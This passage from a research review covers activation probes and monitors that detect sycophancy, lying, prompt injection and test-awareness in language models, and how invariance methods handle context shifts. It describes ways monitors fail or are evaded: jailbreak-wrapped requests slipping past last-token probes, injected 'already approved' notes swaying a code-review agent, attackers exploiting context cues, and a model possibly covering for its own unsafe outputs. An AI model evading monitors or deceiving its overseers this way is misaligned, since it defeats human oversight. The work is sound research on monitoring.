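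The probe reads activations because the model's written answer can be much less useful. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked models to list the requests they had received, the models often gave generic replies, such as promising to provide accurate information. Tillman and Mossing raise the more serious concern that a future model that shares its weights with the monitor might learn to cover for its own unsafe outputs when it sees the monitoring question. An ordinary probe adds no text, so it can't trigger this behaviour.

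### Whether the original activations matter

Activation monitors appeal to designers partly because they read the computation that produced the response. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They kept the model and the type of monitor fixed and changed only whether the monitor read the original computation or the same model's processing of an altered transcript.

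Their first task was sycophancy. The model read an anecdote from an online forum and answered A or B to say whether the writer was in the wrong, with a hint about which answer the user preferred. The team also ran the model without the hint. They kept only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and labelled a case positive if the model had answered differently without the hint. So the model agreed with the user in every case the monitor received, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

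In the second task, the model acted as a software maintainer. It retrieved a pull request (a proposed code change) and accepted or rejected it. The retrieved data included an injected note claiming that a human reviewer had already approved the code. The monitor ran only on pull requests the model had accepted, and had to predict whether the model would have rejected each one without the note.

Oldfield's team built the monitor by training adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. They switched the adapters on only after the exchange had ended, so the original, unmodified model processed the prompt and answer. The team then added a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" and trained the adapters to produce "Yes" or "No". To check that such a monitor can read internal states, they either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it. The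 monitor learned to identify which they had done, although the text didn't show it.

They compared monitors reading the original exchange with three controls:

- **Paraphrased:** another model reworded the prompt. In the pull-request task, the tool output also changed format, but the code stayed the same.
- **Serialized:** the text stayed the same, but the whole exchange appeared inside a single user message.
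- **System-prompted:** the text and turns stayed the same, but a system prompt in front of them said that this was a replay.

The team trained and tested a separate monitor on each version, always to predict the original run's label. They trained each monitor five times, with different random seeds and data splits, and the table shows the average AUROCs. "Answer margin" is a simple score based on how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer in the original run. "Untrained" means asking the model the monitoring question without adapters.

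| Task and model | Untrained | Answer margin | Paraphrased | Serialized | System-prompted | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
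| Pull requests, Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Pull requests, Gemma-4-12B | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Monitors given the original exchange beat all three controls in every row, but their lead over the strongest control was at most 0.014. For sycophancy on Gemma-4-12B, the lead over the two strongest controls was about 0.004, and the 95% confidence intervals included zero. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow because the five runs reused the same pool of examples. With a threshold chosen on validation data, the advantage was larger in some cases. On Qwen3-32B, for example, F1 for sycophancy was 86, compared with 82 for the best control.

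All these monitors had the content of the prompt, including the hint or injected note. The experiment therefore measures only what access to the original computation adds, and its small gains are not evidence that context adds little. A monitor without context would have had only the letter A or B, which is almost useless for detecting whether a hint changed the answer.

The paraphrased control lost much more, between 0.067 and 0.102 on the sycophancy task. That loss combines two effects, because the paraphrase changed the computation and also removed the exact wording the model had responded to. Paraphrasing changed the label in 126 to 172 sycophancy cases per test set, depending on the model. The model followed the hint in both the original and paraphrased runs of these cases, so its answers without the hint must have differed.

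Oldfield and colleagues tested these cases separately, using the original wording. Every method did worse on them. The answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. Monitors that got the original computation had the highest average for all four models, often with a larger lead than in the full test. These cases are probably close calls, in which small details of the original run decide the outcome. If the failures a developer most wants to catch are also close calls, the overall averages understate the benefit of reading the original activations.

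Monitors with the original computation also did better than the controls when the model had not yet seen a hint. Oldfield's team gave Qwen3-14B monitors the exchange without the hint, described the hint in the monitoring question and asked whether it would have changed the answer.

Both tasks used one-letter answers with the model's reasoning switched off, so the gap could be larger or smaller for long agent runs. For the original condition, the team replayed the exact tokens through the model instead of saving its live activations, and found in a check that the two methods gave nearly identical results. A developer who keeps exact transcripts and the same model can probably run such a monitor later and lose little accuracy.

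### Which token to read

Probes often read the activation at the last prompt token, where the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to respond. A monitor can then act before the model writes anything, but it depends on one vector, which also reflects the prompt's wording and ending.

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes at this position on plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda tested the probes on new harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in text meant to get past a model's safeguards, and on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

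| Share of requests flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in plain form | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same harmful requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless, but resembling dangerous ones | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but it would also flag more harmless ones. A larger probe did not reliably help. Using 16 times as many internal dimensions raised recall on wrapped requests by 5.8 percentage points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral, but lowered it by 7.9 for OLMo.

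The signal missing at the last token was still present elsewhere in the prompt. Doda located the original request inside 279 of the missed prompts, and in every one, the same probe gave a high score at the request's own tokens. At the last token, only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the difference between missed and harmless prompts lay in directions the probe read. This shows the practical limit of the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, since the last vector may identify the whole prompt and still get a low score from a probe trained on differently worded prompts.

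Using the probe's highest score across all tokens flagged every wrapped request, but also every harmless one. The probe had been trained only on last tokens, so its scores at other tokens were extrapolations. This failure doesn't rule out probes trained to score every token. Doda had more success with a model of how activations change across the user's message, which compared each sequence with typical harmful and harmless ones. It caught 97% to 98% of wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of harmless ones. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

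Rewording a request can also be enough to change how a probe classifies it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained last-token classifiers on harmful and harmless requests. They then replaced the dangerous content of the harmful requests but kept the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On two datasets and three models, the classifiers labeled only 21% to 37% of the new requests harmless, but 83% to 100% after the requests were paraphrased. The classifiers had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

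For agents, the position in the conversation also affects the last token's activations. Kale and Vishwanath compared each injection with the same point in the same task without the injection. On this comparison, standard probes at the last token before the agent's reply had a median AUROC of 0.87, down from 0.99 on the usual test, and at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the clean points. A text classifier that saw only the latest tool output couldn't use position as a shortcut, but it still relied on formatting, flagging 81% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

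Designers can let training choose the tokens. An attention probe, one of the designs Kramár and colleagues tested, first passes each token's activations through a small network to get a vector y_j, then computes

s = Σ a_j (v · y_j), with a_j = exp(q · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_i)

The vector v scores each token and q determines how much that score counts. Training sets both. Several such heads can run in parallel, and the probe can update its score with little compute as the model writes. But if a persona prompt reveals the label, training is likely to put the weight on the persona's tokens. Restricting the probe to response tokens stops it from reading the persona's tokens directly, but the model's own attention can still carry information about the persona into the response tokens. Lie probes that read only response-side tokens can also fail in unfamiliar contexts.

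### Directions that follow the prompt

A probe's training prompts also affect which direction in activation space it finds. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes that detect whether a model recognizes it is being tested. To build one, researchers average the activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. Noël wrote six test framings and six ordinary-use framings, put them around identical task text, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs.

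Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The similarity was 0.9995 between directions built with the same framings from separate halves of the tasks, but only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, between directions built with different framings. Reading only the last token gave almost the same result, so the low similarity was not simply due to the framing's own tokens dominating the average.

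The choice of framing could reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and test-awareness score was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending only on how the ordinary-use prompts were worded. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Noël chose the framings, so the exact shares would change with another set of framings. Two published studies had reached opposite conclusions about model size, and both results fell within the range Noël produced by changing the framing.

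More tasks under the same framing would not have solved the problem. Noël estimated how reliably the scores would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one framing and unlimited tasks, reliability would approach only 0.021, but with unlimited framings and the original number of tasks, it would approach 0.541. A team building a lie detector faces a similar choice between collecting more questions under one flat-earther prompt and writing more kinds of prompt, and this result favours writing more kinds of prompt.

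## What invariance theory predicts when context shifts

On data like the training data, extra context cannot make the best possible monitor less accurate, because a monitor that receives both the response R and the context C can apply any rule that uses R alone. If we measure error by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, adding C reduces the lowest achievable error by exactly I(Y;C|R), the information that the context adds about the label Y once the response is known.

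A real monitor can still get worse when it receives more text, as the small injection classifier did. More training data can fix that, but the problem described below affects even a perfectly trained monitor.

### Following the better cue

Suppose half of a model's responses are bad, and the monitor has two cues for identifying them. One comes from the response and is right 80% of the time. The other comes from the context, such as whether the system prompt assigns a persona, and is right 90% of the time. Among good responses and among bad ones, the two cues' errors are independent.

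| Response cue | Context cue | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% |
| wrong | right | 18% |
| right | wrong | 8% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% |

The choice of cue matters only when the cues disagree, and in those cases the context cue is right 18 times out of 26. The best rule is therefore to always follow the context cue, which scores 90%. A monitor with only the response scores 80%.

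Suppose personas no longer correlate with lies in deployment, and the context cue is right only half the time. The monitor with both cues falls to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the response-only monitor stays at 80%. If the correlation reverses and the context cue is right 10% of the time, so is the monitor with both cues.

Deployment traffic is usually a mixture. If the context cue has fallen to 50% in a share s of the traffic, the accuracy of the monitor with both cues is

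0.9(1 − s) + 0.5s = 0.9 − 0.4s

This is above 0.8 only when s is below 0.25, so context helps only if less than a quarter of the traffic has shifted. If the cue reverses and is right only 10% of the time in the shifted part, the limit drops to one eighth. A designer who expects shifts to be rare and harmless could reasonably still use context. But an attacker who writes the prompt can choose to be in the shifted part, so a monitor that is accurate on average can still be useless against attacks.

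A weaker context cue can do damage without changing any decision at the usual threshold of 0.5. Suppose the context cue is right 75% of the time before the shift. When the cues disagree, the response cue is now right more often (20% of all data, against 15%), so the best rule follows the response cue and is right 80% of the time before and after any shift. But the context cue still affects the estimated probability that the response is bad. When the response cue points to "bad", that probability is 92% if the context cue agrees and 57% if it doesn't.

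A team that sets its threshold at 0.9 will flag a response only when both cues point to "bad". On the training data, this gives a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. If the context cue's accuracy falls to 50%, recall drops to 40% and the false positive rate doubles to 10%. The AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.80, the same as the response-only monitor's, so a team that compares the two monitors by AUROC after the shift will not notice that its threshold now misses more bad responses and flags more good ones.

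### Why the response cue is imperfect

If annotators labelled the responses without the context, a perfect reader would gain nothing from it. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show why an imperfect reader uses it anyway. In their model, a hidden factor influences a relevant feature and an irrelevant one, and only the relevant feature affects the label. Ordinary linear regression gives the irrelevant feature a weight of zero. They then add noise to the measurement of the relevant feature. If we set every other variance and coefficient in their formula to 1 and call the variance of the noise v, the weights become

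relevant feature: 3/(3 + 2v)  irrelevant feature: v/(3 + 2v)

Without noise, the relevant feature has weight 1 and the other has weight 0. The weights are equal at v = 3, and as the noise grows further, the relevant feature's weight approaches 0 while the other's approaches one half. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect features a network learns from limited data act like this noise. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also reports that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

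Their experiments on text fit the model. They trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews and replaced some words with random ones. When they replaced the words that people had identified as deciding the label, accuracy fell by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp reviews. When they replaced the other words, it fell by about 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% on Yelp.

A designer can therefore sometimes reduce a monitor's reliance on context by extracting a more accurate cue from the response. If the response cue in the example were right 95% of the time, the monitor would follow it whenever the two cues disagreed, and accuracy would stay at 95% even if the context cue failed. The scores would still change with the context, as in the 75% case, but by less.

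### Invariant predictors

A team with data from several domains can look for a rule that works in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the standard definition. Let X be everything the monitor receives. A function Φ turns X into a representation, perhaps discarding some of it, and a classifier w turns the representation into a score. L_e(f) is the average loss of a predictor f in domain e. The combined predictor w∘Φ, which applies Φ and then w, is *invariant* across a set of domains if

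w ∈ argmin_v L_e(v∘Φ) for every domain e

In words, replacing w with a domain-specific classifier on the same representation would not lower the loss in any domain. For log loss and squared error, the average label given Φ(X) = h must therefore be the same in every domain where h occurs. If the label is yes-or-no, a given value of the representation must imply the same probability of bad behaviour in every domain where it occurs.

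Invariance alone is not enough, because a representation that discards everything also satisfies the definition if bad behaviour is equally common in every domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore looks for the most accurate invariant predictor:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e L_e(w∘Φ)
subject to: w ∈ argmin_v L_e(v∘Φ) for every training domain e

The sum is the loss over all training domains. Minimizing it without the constraint would be ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). The constraint applies the definition of invariance to the domains the team has. The choice of Φ determines which information is kept, and w is the rule for scoring it.

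This problem is hard to solve, because checking a single Φ means finding the best classifier for every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation called IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw L_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the score itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. The derivative measures how much the loss in domain e would change if we scaled all the scores slightly up or down, and it is zero when the scale already suits that domain. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

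To apply this to the 80/90 example, suppose the training data come from two equally large domains, and the context cue is right 95% of the time in domain A and 85% in domain B. Across both domains, the cue is right 90% of the time, as in the original example.

| Probability that the response is bad | Domain A | Domain B | Deployment, context cue at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response cue points to "bad" | 80% | 80% | 80% |
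| Response cue points to "bad", context cue to "bad" | 99% | 96% | 80% |
| Response cue points to "acceptable", context cue to "bad" | 83% | 59% | 20% |

P(Y|R) is stable and P(Y|R,C) is not, so the constraint excludes a representation that keeps both cues. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) analyses two-cue problems of this form and proves that any two domains where the unstable cue has different accuracies are enough to identify the invariant predictors. There are only two such predictors, one that uses the stable cue and one that ignores both cues.

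For this purpose, a probe on the activations at response tokens counts as having both R and C, since it is not context-blind.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was 5 or more, flipped at random a quarter of the time. They coloured each image to match the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, although Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky's team used the test domain to choose IRM's settings.

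A third model, which corresponds to a context-blind monitor, saw the images in grey and reached 73.5% and 73.0%. When the designer knows which input is unreliable and the label doesn't depend on it, removing that input is simpler than training a model to ignore it, and in this case it worked better.

### When the stable rule needs the context

In the hint-matching example, where the label records whether the model's answer agrees with the user's hint, the same definition instead favours showing the monitor the context. The chance that an answer of A is a match depends on how often users hint at A, so P(Y|R) changes from domain to domain, while P(Y|R,C) is 1 in every domain if the answer matches the hint and 0 if it doesn't. A monitor has to see both the hint and the answer to be invariant and useful.

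Invariance theory favours inputs with a stable relation to the label, however many there are. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, for variables linked by cause and effect and given sufficiently varied domains, the invariant sets of inputs are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its effects. The hint and the answer are both direct causes of a match, so dropping either breaks the invariance. In theory, adding an input that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label preserves the invariance, so several sets can be invariant.

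"Sufficiently varied" domains must meet two requirements, and either can fail without the other. The domains must vary the causes of the label enough to reveal when a set of inputs omits a cause, and they must disturb the label's effects enough to reveal when the set includes an effect. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds a condition for its own setting, that spurious inputs can't exactly compensate for a missing cause.

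Patel also assumes that the causes determine the label in the same way in every domain. This assumption would fail if two annotation teams had different policies on role-play, and a method that compares the domains might then reject an input that the monitor needs.

The response isn't guaranteed to be stable either. The 80/90 example assumes that the response cue stays at 80%. If a developer updates the model and its lies become better worded, that figure can fall while the context cue's figure stays the same.

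### Whether the text causes the label

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect. The direction matters because the mechanism that turns causes into effects often stays the same when the causes become more or less common. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) therefore argues that classifiers that predict effects from causes should be more robust to a change in their inputs, but notes that many classifiers predict causes from effects.

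Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use this distinction to work out how to train a classifier that disregards something. Let Z be information that should not affect the score, such as whether the prompt assigns a persona. X(z) is the input the monitor would have received if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A monitor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

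f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Ordinary datasets don't contain both versions of the same example, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a consequence measurable in ordinary data. This consequence depends on the causal direction and on why Z and the label are correlated.

| Causal direction | Source of the correlation | What an invariant monitor must satisfy |
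|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | A shared cause, or selection of examples | Same scores with and without the persona, among bad responses and among acceptable ones separately |
| The text causes the label | A shared cause | Same scores with and without the persona overall |
| The text causes the label | Selection of examples | Same as the first row, if the correlation is purely spurious |

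"Same scores" means the same distribution of scores. The middle row is f(X) ⊥ Z and the other two are f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where ⊥ means statistical independence. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so the designer has to work out which case applies.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) determines the causal direction between text and label by how the data were produced. If the text existed first and annotators then labelled it, the text causes the label. Most toxicity and harmfulness monitors fit this case. If the label depends on the context, the whole exchange is the text that causes it.

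Persona-based lie detection data often have the reverse causal order. The team decides it wants a lie, then writes a prompt to produce one, and the model responds last. The intended label is therefore a cause of both the prompt and the response, and Patel's result excludes inputs that are effects of the label. If the team then checks each answer and discards the failures, it adds selection, which requires the same condition.

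Some labels describe a hidden property of the model, such as whether it was trying to deceive. That property exists before the response and shapes it, so the label causes the text. The survey classes review sentiment the same way, presumably because the writer's opinion comes before the review.

The causal direction can be debatable even for simple tasks. In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one student recalls the view that recognizing digits is anticausal, since the writer's intention produced the pixels. The other replies that human annotators produced the labels by looking at the pixels. Both are right, because the first is talking about the digit the writer intended and the second about the digit an annotator recorded. A monitor's designer has the same choice between "the model intended to deceive" and "an annotator thought this was deceptive", and one dataset may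 contain both kinds of label. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends recording the direction while collecting the data, when someone still knows it.

Choosing the wrong condition made classifiers measurably worse in tests by Veitch and colleagues, who trained BERT classifiers with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one test, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the marks correlated with the review's score, which was the label. Switching the marks changed as few as 1.4% of predictions with the matching penalty, but at least 2.8% with the mismatched one, which also reduced accuracy. In a second test, they used real correlations between sentiment and the label, and swapped positive and negative adjectives. On data where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps than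 it was with no penalty.

Neither penalty would help with the flat-earther dataset, because every lie in it has a persona, and the team needs lies both with and without one to compare their scores. The team has to add new data, such as lies told under an ordinary prompt and true answers given under a strange one.

It is also unclear what counterfactual invariance holds fixed as "everything else." Telling a model to play a flat-earther changes its answer. If the answer is allowed to change with the persona, then the persona causes the false statement, and an invariant monitor may not use it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Their invariant predictor leaves out any feature that Z influences and that also affects the label, even when that feature would help in every domain, so it does not always perform best in the worst case.

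Requiring equal scores overall has a similar flaw. If personas produce more lies, a monitor can meet this requirement only by missing some of those lies or flagging honest answers elsewhere.

The designer can avoid this with a narrower requirement, that the score stay the same when the prompt changes but the wording of the response does not. This makes sense when the label depends only on the response. It would be a mistake for hint matching, because changing the hint changes the correct label.

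### How many domains the guarantees require

*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that with only one training domain, IRM's constraint adds nothing and the method reduces to ordinary training. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, since every part has the same correlations.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many domains IRM needs in a simple model. Each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and d_e environmental features, whose average for each label varies by domain. All the features are normally distributed. If the monitor receives a linear mixture of these features and the representation is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than d_e domains. With d_e domains or fewer, the solution generally relies on environmental features. A predictor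 that uses only environmental features can even satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

Two unstable context cues can combine into a representation that looks invariant. Suppose the persona cue is right 95% of the time in domain A and 85% in domain B, while a prompt-length cue is right 85% of the time in A and 95% in B. Each cue is visibly unstable on its own, but the number of cues that point to "bad" has exactly the same relation to the label in both domains, so a representation that counts them passes as invariant. Both cues can still fail in deployment. A third domain in which both were weak would expose the problem.

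For a probe, d_e is the number of independent ways the context can affect the activations. Nobody knows this number for a real model, but activation vectors have thousands of entries, so a team with a handful of datasets can't assume it has enough.

The domains also have to differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the spurious features vary between domains with a quantity γ. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are invariant. In one version of their model, where the domains also disturb the spurious features in every direction, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

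k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

where d is the number of features, k is the number of invariant dimensions and E is the number of domains. Adding domains spreads the same total over more datasets, while doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. If we carry this scaling over to the 80/90 example, domains with context cues at 92% and 88% would need about six times as much data as domains at 95% and 85%. A few very different kinds of prompt should therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

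Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant direction from a reasonable amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could. This result depends on an unproven assumption that a related problem is hard, and it concerns the worst case.

### Nonlinear features and finite samples

The count of domains applies to linear representations. For nonlinear ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look invariant without being so. They construct one that ignores the environmental features on inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, and it matches the invariant predictor on almost all of the training data. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it gives the same answers as a predictor trained the ordinary way, and if the correlations between the environmental features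 and the label reverse there, it is almost always wrong. A monitor trained with IRM could therefore pass every check on its training domains and still rely on the persona when given a new kind of prompt.

IRMv1 can fail in much simpler cases. Kamath and colleagues show this with a version of the example in which the context cue never changes the decision. The stable cue is right 90% of the time, and the unstable cue is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. They test the predictors where the unstable cue is right only 10% of the time. The squared error is 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training, and 0.38 for IRMv1 with a very heavy penalty. With that penalty, IRMv1 relied on the unstable cue more than ordinary training did.

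The failure comes from the shortcut that makes IRMv1 practical, which checks only whether multiplying all the scores by a constant would reduce the loss. Some predictors pass this check in every domain even though the same score implies different probabilities in different domains. Adding more training domains doesn't remove the failure if the unstable cue remains fairly accurate in all of them.

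Those results assume unlimited data. With finite samples, even a stable cue's measured accuracy varies slightly between domains, so probably no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three training domains in which the stable cue's error rate is 25%. When they changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% for the stable cue, the strict linear version of IRM returned a predictor that used neither cue. A softer penalty allows for such noise, but there is no established way to choose its weight, λ, without data from the target domain.

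Statistical tests of invariance have a similar problem. They were meant to reject a truly invariant set of inputs only 5% of the time, but one natural design that Patel tried did so 49% of the time, and another did so every time. The test Patel selected was better but still rejected too often. A designer who used such a test to decide whether to give the monitor the context could easily reject inputs that are stable.

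Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the conditions that would guarantee the success of domain generalization methods in new domains can't be verified from a few training domains. A method that pushes towards those conditions may also discard information that every good predictor needs. They offer this as an explanation for why such methods have not consistently beaten ordinary training. For a monitor, this could mean that a heavy penalty meant to remove the persona also removes evidence of the lie.

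### When bad behaviour becomes rarer

A change in the share of bad responses also disrupts response-only monitors. Teams often train on balanced data, but suppose only 1% of the responses in deployment are bad. Out of 10,000 responses, the response cue will flag 80 of the 100 bad ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. The probability that a flagged response is bad falls from 80% on balanced data to 3.9%, even though the cue's error rates are unchanged.

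P(Y|R) was therefore stable in the example only because the base rate was. If η is the share of bad responses, the log-odds that a response is bad are

log(η / (1 − η)) + log(P(R|bad) / P(R|acceptable))

The first term depends only on the base rate, and the second is the evidence from the response. Rosenfeld and colleagues' best invariant predictor includes the first term as a constant because their model holds η fixed. Veitch and colleagues also restrict their guarantee to shifts that leave the base rate unchanged.

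A team that can estimate the new base rate can correct the scores by replacing the first term. In the example, that term changes from 0 to −4.6, while the evidence from a "bad" response cue stays at +1.4. This correction assumes that bad responses have become rarer but are otherwise the same. It changes what a score means but not how the monitor ranks responses, so recall and the false positive rate stay the same if the team shifts the threshold by the same amount as the scores.

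IRM can also wrongly exclude the response cue when the training domains have different base rates. If half of the responses in one domain are bad and a tenth in another, a response that the cue marks as bad has an 80% chance of being bad in the first domain and a 31% chance in the second. The constraint would then rule out the cue, even though it is equally reliable in both. Reweighting each domain to the same share of bad responses before comparing them avoids this error.

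## What domain generalization experiments found

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for making classifiers work in new domains, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods, including IRM, with ordinary training (ERM) under the same conditions.

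Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each split into domains. In PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In Terra Incognita, they are the locations of four wildlife cameras. Another dataset is a version of the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to test IRM. Colour predicts the label in two of its domains, and the relation reverses in the third. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 neural networks in total.

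Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or IRM's penalty weight λ. The researchers tried 20 random combinations for each method and compared three rules for picking the best one. The table gives average accuracy (%) in the hidden domains.

| Rule for picking the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
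|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Accuracy on each training domain after training on the others | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Accuracy on examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Under every rule, the best method's average was within one point of ERM's. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Some earlier gains probably came from comparing a new method with a weak version of ordinary training.

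### How the selection rule favours the shortcut

IRM's lead of almost 12 points on the coloured digits appears only when the settings are chosen using data from the test domain. A developer preparing for an unknown domain has no such data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this selection method an oracle and ask researchers to label results that depend on it.

Held-out examples from the training domains contain the same shortcut as the training data. When colour predicts the label in both training domains, a model that uses colour scores higher on these examples than one that ignores it, so the rule picks the settings where IRM has the least effect. The average accuracies are consistent with this explanation. A model can reach 75% accuracy from shape alone, and one that scored 75% in two domains and 10% in the one with reversed colours would average about 53%, close to what both methods achieved.

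A team training a lie detector could undo its own precautions by using held-out persona conversations to choose the layer, the penalty or when to stop training. It would then tend to choose the settings that best detect the persona.

Holding out a whole domain gave the worst results on the coloured digits, though it should help, probably because there are only three domains. One is hidden for the final test and another is held out to choose settings, so each trial run trains on a single domain, where IRM's constraint adds nothing. If colour has opposite meanings in the two domains left after the test domain is removed, any model that learns from one fails on the other, and the rule may select settings under which the model learns almost nothing. The coloured digits account for about four-fifths of ERM's drop from 67.0 to 63.8. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is still a sensible rule for a monitor,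 but a team with two or three datasets can't expect much from it.

### Later benchmark results

The published version of the DomainBed paper covers fourteen algorithms and concludes that none beats ERM by more than one point, as quoted in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper also cites a study from the same year by Teterwak and colleagues, in which a better-tuned ERM beat all recent methods on DomainBed. Results for safety classifiers have been similar so far. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), none of seven standard fixes closed the gap for malicious-prompt classifiers on unseen datasets.

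Scores on the image benchmarks have nevertheless risen a great deal. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) raises the possibility that stronger pretrained models, rather than better methods, explain the rise. Zhu's team got results consistent with that. On PACS, where DomainBed's ERM reached 85.7%, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and got 98.6%, the same as the best specialised method. With another family of pretrained models, moving from a small version to a large one raised accuracy from 87.6% to 96.1%.

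A linear probe on a language model has the same design, so reading a stronger model's activations might help more than adding an invariance penalty, but only if PACS presents the same kind of difficulty as a misleading prompt.

### Benchmarks that never punish a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes relying on a shortcut lower a model's test accuracy. Their evidence is that, across many models, higher accuracy on the training domains goes with higher accuracy on the test domains, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If shortcuts were raising accuracy on the training domains and lowering it on the test domains, this pattern should break down.

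A benchmark can include a shift and still miss the problem. In the 80/90 example, if the context cue's accuracy falls from 90% in training to 85% in the test domain, the monitor that follows it still beats the response-only monitor, 85% to 80%. Results from a benchmark built on this domain would show accuracy on the line and favor the monitor with context. The monitor that relies on the shortcut would score worse than the response-only monitor only if the context cue became less accurate than the response cue, which here means falling below 80%.

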